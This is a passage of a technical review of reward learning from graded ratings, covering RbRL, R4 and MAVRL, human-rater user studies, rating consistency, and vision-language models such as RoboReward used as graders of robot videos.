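| Experiment | Rater and feedback | Result |
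|---|---|---|
| White and colleagues, Walker | Program, online, ten runs per setting | More classes gave higher returns, and five or six beat pairwise preferences |
| White and colleagues, Quadruped | Program, online, ten runs per setting | Two or three classes beat preferences, and more classes lowered returns |
| White and colleagues, Cheetah | One of the researchers, online, three runs per setting | Three to seven classes did better than two or eight |
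| Kharyal and colleagues, Reacher | Program, offline | R4 changed little with the number of classes, while RbRL changed a lot |

The decline on Quadruped must come from RbRL making worse use of more informative grades. The program uses equal-width bins, so a six-class scale contains every threshold of the two-class and three-class scales, and its grades determine what the coarser grades would have been. The program also made no mistakes, so the six-class grades lost no information.

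White and colleagues suspect that the placement of the thresholds is the cause, and using more classes can leave some of them nearly empty in RbRL. Results from Rose and colleagues on Cheetah suggest that the best placement also changes with the number of classes. In their best settings for the original RbRL formula, the top class started at a segment reward of 12.5 with two classes and 16.7 with six. An experiment that varies the number of classes but keeps the threshold for the top class fixed may therefore favor some numbers of classes over others.

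A second reason is the constant $k$. More classes provide more information, but with $k$ fixed, RbRL also treats each grade as less reliable. Which effect is larger can differ between tasks. More classes would help when returns spread over the whole scale, but not when they bunch near the bottom. This would fit the opposite results for Walker and Quadruped, though nobody has tested it by adjusting $k$ for each number of classes.

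The Cheetah result probably has a different cause, because the rater was a person. White and colleagues argue that people struggle to give each of eight grades a clear meaning, and so use them inconsistently. A program with fixed thresholds doesn't have this problem. The evidence is weak, however, because one rater graded all 21 runs and may have improved with practice or become tired. In the ERL-VLM study, which used ratings from a vision-language model, four classes also did worse than two or three.

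R4's steadiness on Reacher is unsurprising, because R4 has no $k$ to adjust and the dataset had equal numbers in each class, so no class could be nearly empty. The result is useful to someone who doesn't know how many grades to offer, but it comes from one task and a rater that is equally reliable on every scale.

### Ratings alone and with other feedback

MAVRL, a method by Baur and colleagues, learns from ratings and three other kinds of feedback: pairwise comparisons, expert demonstrations and stops, in which a supervisor halts an agent that has behaved badly for too long. Its reward model predicts a normal distribution over the reward for each state and action instead of a single number, so it also estimates its own uncertainty. Training increases the joint probability of all the feedback, with a penalty for moving away from a prior with mean 0 and variance 1.

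For ratings, MAVRL uses an ordered logit model. With cutpoints $\psi_1 < \ldots < \psi_{n-1}$ between the classes, and $\psi_0 = -\infty$ and $\psi_n = +\infty$ at the ends, the probability of class $i$ is

$$P(c = i \mid \tau) = F(\psi_{i+1} - \hat G) - F(\psi_i - \hat G), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Suppose there are three classes, with cutpoints at 1 and 3. A trajectory with a predicted return of 2 has probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27% of being in the bottom, middle and top classes. At a return of 4, the probabilities are 5%, 22% and 73%. As in RbRL, a higher return always makes the top class more likely. A middle class is most likely when the predicted return is exactly halfway between its cutpoints. Training therefore pulls the predicted returns of all trajectories in a middle class towards the same value, which is also Kharyal and colleagues' objection to RbRL.

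Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks: swinging a two-link pendulum up to a target height (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). A program simulated all the feedback in advance, and the researchers trained policies once the rewards had been learned. Returns in the table are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the return of a policy trained on the environment reward.

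| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

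Rewards learned from ratings alone performed very well on Acrobot and CartPole, but the standard rewards for these tasks are almost constant. CartPole gives 1 point for each step that the pole stays up, and Acrobot subtracts 1 point for each step before it reaches the target, so a learned reward needs little more than the right sign. On LunarLander, which has a more complicated reward, the rewards learned from ratings reached only 56.6. In one of the grids, ratings identified the goal reliably but gave little information about the squares around it.

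The simulated raters were also noisier than the simulated judges of comparisons. With the published settings, if two segments' average rewards per step differ by 0.5, a judge picks the better one 92% of the time. If a cutpoint lies halfway between the same two segments, a rater puts each one on the correct side only 56% of the time. The low scores for ratings on the grids may therefore be due more to the chosen noise than to the use of ratings.

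The last column of the table has a different advantage because it uses all the labels from the other four columns. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total number of labels, combining all four types no longer helped on the grids. With 64 labels on the cliff grid, ratings alone scored 61.6 and all four types together scored 61.9. On LunarLander, with 256 labels, the combination scored 112.4, but demonstrations alone did slightly better.

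Combining ratings with only demonstrations gave a clearer gain. On the cliff grid, this pair scored 99.1 with the same 64 labels, compared with 45.4 for demonstrations alone. Demonstrations show where an expert goes, while ratings also cover poor behaviour, so each can fill gaps in the other. The scores are unstable, though. With 64 labels on the cliff grid, ratings alone scored 41.1 in the first experiment and 61.6 in the second, after the researchers had tuned the settings again. They chose those settings based on the policy's return under the environment reward, which a user with only ratings couldn't measure.

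Baur and colleagues also added random errors to the quality that the simulated rater perceived, which the model did not account for. With ratings alone, the score fell from 41.1 to 29.6 on the cliff grid and from 58.8 to 30.0 on the sparse grid. With all four kinds of feedback, it stayed at 100 on both. Baur and colleagues conclude that the other kinds compensated for the bad ratings. But the score would also have stayed at 100 if the ratings had contributed little even without the errors. A run with only the other three kinds would distinguish the two explanations.

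## Do ratings given by people work as well?

Most of these experiments use simulated raters, which apply fixed thresholds and aren't affected by fatigue. To test ratings from people, Kharyal et al. and White et al. each asked volunteers to grade simulated robots, then trained policies on the ratings.

### Eight people rate two robots

Kharyal and colleagues recruited eight people, of whom seven rated Reacher and six rated Hopper. They graded up to 159 clips of Reacher and 115 of Hopper, taken at random from an agent's training. Each person chose how many grades to use, with a minimum of two. They could replay a clip, skip it if they were unsure, or add a new lowest grade when they saw something worse than before.

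The researchers drew 100 ratings at random from each person's set for a task and trained five reward models on them. They then used each model to train a separate SAC agent in the simulator, so only the feedback was offline. The table gives means and standard deviations for the two methods.

| Task | Measure | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Final return | -27.7 ± 6.7 | -44.6 ± 5.6 | 0.0047 |
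| Reacher | Area under the curve | -14,841 ± 2,836 | -23,085 ± 3,415 | 0.0059 |
| Hopper | Final return | 1,410 ± 239 | 724 ± 364 | 0.0055 |
| Hopper | Area under the curve | 213,166 ± 33,446 | 105,723 ± 42,150 | 0.0012 |

All four p-values are below 0.0125, the Bonferroni threshold for four tests. This result is more consistent than that of the offline experiment with simulated ratings, where only one of six comparisons remained significant after correction.

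The Reacher test doesn't seem to count seven people, though. With $m$ results per method, and the published spreads read as population standard deviations, the t-value for the final return is

$$t = \frac{44.62 - 27.65}{\sqrt{(6.71^2 + 5.62^2)/(m-1)}}$$

This formula gives a t-value of 4.75 for seven results and 3.88 for five. The published t-value is 3.88, and the published p-value also fits five results. The same formula reproduces Hopper's t-value with six results, one for each participant. The Reacher test may have left out two people, or it may have counted the five training repeats instead of the participants. Using five results doesn't exaggerate the finding, since seven people with the same mean and spread would have given a p-value of about 0.0005. But if two people were left out, their results could change the mean.

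A paired test would suit this design better because each person's ratings trained both methods. It would compare R4 with RbRL within each person and leave out the differences between people.

The policies were not very good. On Reacher, RbRL's average return of -44.6 is about the same as the worst clip's in the dataset (-45.0), and R4's is worse than the average clip's (-13.3). On Hopper, the best clip scored 826 points in at most 200 steps, a pace that would give over 4,000 points in a full episode of 1,000 steps. Hopper's standard reward gives 1 point for each step the robot stays up, so a robot that stood still for a whole episode would score about 1,000. RbRL's average is below that, but R4's is above it, so at least some of R4's agents must have moved forward.

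Hopper's clips also varied in length, so a reward model could fit many of their grades from length alone. In Reacher, every clip lasted 50 steps, which rules out that shortcut, and R4 still beat RbRL.

### What the participants knew and how they graded

Participants read instructions on what good behaviour looks like. For Reacher, the best behaviour was keeping the arm's tip near the target throughout the clip, followed by reaching the target several times, then reaching it once and leaving. The worst was never getting close or moving too fast. The instructions also described slow, controlled movement as better than fast, unstable movement.

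The instructions described Reacher's environment reward almost exactly, including its penalties for distance and torque, so it is fair to score the agents by that reward. But the study therefore tested whether people can apply a given standard well enough to train a robot, and it provides little evidence about tasks where raters have to work out what counts as good. Six of the eight participants listed reinforcement learning, machine learning or artificial intelligence as their expertise, so other raters might find the grading harder.

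People graded very differently even with shared instructions, using between 4 and 12 classes. When a class held only one clip, R4 had to use that clip in all 64 draws of every update, so if the rater misjudged it, the error affected every update.

Letting people choose their own scale may also have put RbRL at a disadvantage. If the researchers kept $k$ fixed, RbRL treated a person who used a 12-grade scale as far less reliable than one who used a 4-grade scale.

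People often gave different grades to clips with similar environment returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings reflect preferences that the environment reward doesn't capture, but the raters could equally have been inconsistent. Showing raters some clips twice would help distinguish these explanations, because a real preference should produce the same grade again.

They also report only a small gap between R4 trained on people's ratings and R4 trained on simulated ones. The gap can be roughly estimated from R4's average return on Reacher, which was -27.7 in the user study and -19.9 in their offline experiment with balanced simulated ratings. That difference is a little under half of R4's lead over RbRL in the user study.

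Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in this study gave pairwise preferences, so this doesn't show that ratings are easier to give than preferences. The first three of the eight participants never saw the survey, but the averages are consistent with seven responses, so some of the other five probably answered once for each task.

### Why the grades can't simply be pooled

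Kharyal and colleagues released the ratings. For each person, the dataset contains the states and actions in each clip, the raw grades and the environment returns. People used an average of 6.22 classes for Reacher and 6.57 for Hopper. Each person's count is a whole number, so these averages require at least nine raters for Reacher (56 divided by 9) and seven for Hopper (46 divided by 7). The dataset may therefore include people who aren't in the reported results.

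Combining everyone's ratings into one training set causes problems because people use the same number to mean different things. Suppose one rater uses grades from 0 to 3 and gives a 3 to a Hopper clip with several hops, while another uses 0 to 9 and gives a 5 to a clip with a single hop. The combined dataset would rank the single hop higher. Dividing each grade by the maximum on the rater's scale fixes this case, since the first clip then scores 1.0 and the second 0.56, but it doesn't correct for differences in strictness. If the second rater were lenient enough to give a 9 to any clip with a hop, the single hop would also score 1.0.

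Modeling each rater can handle both differences. The ordered logit model in MAVRL, for example, could keep one reward model for everyone but learn separate cutpoints for each person. This uses up some of the data, since a rater with 12 grades needs 11 cutpoints and has supplied only 100 ratings. A simpler option with R4 is to fill each draw with clips graded by the same person, so that the loss never compares one person's grade with another's.

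Both solutions assume that people agree on which clips are better and differ only in how they use the scale. If one person values speed and another values caution, their ratings come from different rewards, and adjusting the scale will not reconcile them. Kharyal and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate reward model for each person.

### Would the same person give the same grade again?

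Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this directly with 90 online workers, who watched clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Each clip lasted three seconds and showed one action. Half the workers could answer only "good" or "bad", and the other half gave a score from 0 to 10. After 100 clips, the workers saw the same 100 again without warning.

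The table shows how often people agreed with their own earlier answer. The last column shows how often they would have agreed by guessing, with guesses spread evenly over the scale.

| Answer | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, exactly the same | 25.2% | 9.1% |
| 0 to 10, within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% |
| 0 to 10, within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% |

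Yu and colleagues point out that the difference between the two kinds of feedback disappears if answers up to two points apart count as agreement. This rule is generous, since it accepts five of the eleven possible scores when the score being matched is near the middle of the scale. But guessing would still produce agreement less often under this rule than when choosing between two options, so the scores did contain more than a coarse good-or-bad judgement.

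About 42% of the repeated scores differed by at least two points. Someone who uses 10 or 12 grades, as some of Kharyal's participants did, could therefore often give the same clip two grades that are two or more classes apart. R4's noise test used errors of one class on a scale of four, so it doesn't cover errors this large.

Rating on a long scale took almost no extra time. Sessions averaged 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes 22 seconds with two options. It may therefore make sense to collect fine grades and merge neighbouring ones later, because splitting a coarse grade requires watching the clip again.

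People's ratings also drifted, and since the clips were identical both times, any change in a person's average had to come from the person. After correction for multiple tests, 27 of the 45 people who gave scores rated significantly differently the second time, compared with 15 of the 45 who had two options. More people became more generous than became stricter.

In an offline dataset, the harm from drift in a rater's standards depends on the order of the clips. If the order is random, drift adds noise to the grades. If the clips appear in the order an agent produced them, later clips are usually better, and a rater who becomes more generous over time will exaggerate the improvement.

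The differences between people were larger still. A typical person's scores differed significantly from those of 84% of the others in the group, or 58% with only two options. Everyone had watched the same clips, so this is direct evidence against pooling raw grades. Some of the variation may come from carelessness, since the researchers deliberately didn't restrict the study to top-rated workers.

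They then trained a separate agent for the real robot arm on each person's feedback, using the feedback on each action as that action's reward. Possible returns ranged from -50 to 14. Agents trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores counted as negative, had average returns 0.9 points lower than agents trained on good-or-bad labels. A filter called STEADY sorts a person's scores into a positive and a negative group and gives extra weight to scores far from the other group. With STEADY, returns were 4.2 points higher than with the labels. Finer ratings helped here only after the algorithm adjusted for how each person used the scale. Each clip covered a single action, so no grade had to be divided among many steps.

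A better interface may also keep people's scores consistent. The one in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) shows four earlier clips and their scores beside each new clip. Two have predicted returns close to the new clip's, and two show similar movements. Users can revise the old scores or skip a clip. The method trained a good policy for pressing a button in MetaWorld with about 300 scores, which people gave while the policy was learning. Only a handful of people tried it, and the experiment had no version without the earlier clips, so the effect of showing them on consistency is unknown.

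### Ratings against comparisons

White and colleagues had 20 people give both ratings and preferences. Seven worked with Cheetah, seven with Swimmer and six with Hopper, which they had to teach a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes on each kind of feedback, in random order with a break between. The clips lasted one or two seconds, the ratings had only two classes, and the feedback was online.

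On average, people gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 preferences a minute. Each rating or preference carries at most one bit, so ratings could supply up to 61% more information in the same time. The gap was largest on Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. The researchers think this is because people had to choose between clips that looked very similar. With ratings, a person can give both clips the same grade, but this leaves them unordered.

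People got through fewer clips a minute when rating (14.0) than when comparing (17.4), because each comparison covers two clips. This matters if recordings are scarcer than the rater's time.

The results for the learned policies are less clear than the difference in speed.

| Task | Result for people new to the task | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | Ratings and preferences did about equally well | One run with ratings failed badly |
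| Swimmer | Ratings did as well as preferences or better | Seven people, with results shown as curves |
| Hopper backflip | Both methods learned a backflip | The researchers judged videos of the best policies |

The researchers preferred the backflip from ratings, but ratings were the method they had proposed, which may have biased their judgment. They also report that ratings did better on both Cheetah and Swimmer when they kept only the three most successful of the seven participants. Choosing participants after seeing the results favors a method whose results vary a lot, so this is weak evidence for ratings. When one of the researchers gave the feedback, ratings did better on both tasks, but each method was run only once.

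People found giving preferences more demanding and discouraging than giving ratings, and felt they had done the task better with ratings. But they liked the two methods equally.

The study can't separate the effect of the feedback type from that of the algorithm, because it trained the reward model with the RbRL loss for ratings and a different loss for preferences. It also didn't test three or more rating classes, where each rating can carry more information but people are less likely to repeat their exact answer. R4's user study used more classes but didn't collect preferences. A direct test would collect ratings and preferences from the same people on the same clips, then train the same reward model on pairs from each.

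People can also say how strongly they prefer one clip to another, which captures the size of a difference without requiring them to keep an absolute scale in mind. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users compared two trajectories by moving a slider between them. Users found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, just as expressive, but the rewards learned from slider answers were significantly better, both in simulation and with people.

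### Grades from vision-language models

People are slow and inconsistent graders, so a model that grades recordings would be useful if its grades matched theirs. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 video recordings of real robots. Each model read a task description and graded the recording from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete).

These grades depend only on the final state, so a robot that jerks an object around and then puts it in the right place can still get a 5. They are simpler to use than ratings of a whole trajectory because they can serve directly as the reward for the last step. El Asri and colleagues warned against using whole-trajectory ratings that way.

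The fairest comparison with people uses 1,000 recordings from the RoboArena collection, in which robots attempted tasks and human evaluators scored their progress from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five grades. The table shows the average distance between each model's grade and the reference grade. Lee and colleagues trained their own models, RoboReward 8B and 4B, on 45,072 graded examples.

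| Model | Error on RoboArena | Error on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.83 | 1.49 |

If the human grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a program that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The best models are clearly better, but with an error of 0.77 they are still often off by a full grade. Gemini 3 Pro would do no better than the program that always answers 3. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate.

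Errors on the full benchmark are harder to interpret because most of the other labels didn't originally come from people. The researchers took recordings of successful demonstrations and created failures from them by changing the instructions or cutting the videos short. GPT-5 mini helped design the changed instructions and checked the resulting grades. A person then reviewed each test example alongside its proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasoning, and the researchers discarded any that the person rejected. This process favours grades close to those GPT-5 mini would give, which may partly explain why GPT-5 mini beat the larger GPT-5. But it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, so the labels are probably not the only reason.

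Training also helped less on the human scores. It reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's error by 0.23 on the full benchmark but by only 0.08 on RoboArena. The difference between two people's grades for the same recording would be a natural point of comparison for all these errors, but it can't be calculated from the checks because only one person checked each test example.

Some of the models' mistakes would be hard to average out. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a 5 to a robot that had failed to open a drawer and a 2 to one that had succeeded. In its description of the failed attempt, the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. A robot trained on such grades could learn to reach for the handle and stop there.

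Lee and colleagues used a real robot arm to test the effect on learning. They started with a policy trained on demonstrations and improved it by reinforcement learning, with a person or a model grading each attempt as it happened. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
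| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward 8B was clearly better than Gemini on the toy task, but the gap between it and the human reward is less certain. Even the difference between 75% and 50% has a p-value of about 0.19 with 20 trials each. The person also gave only success or failure, while the models graded from 1 to 5. In the researchers' simulations, policies trained faster on learned rewards with five grades than on those with two. The finer scale may therefore have helped RoboReward 8B, and its judgement could be further from a person's than these success rates suggest.
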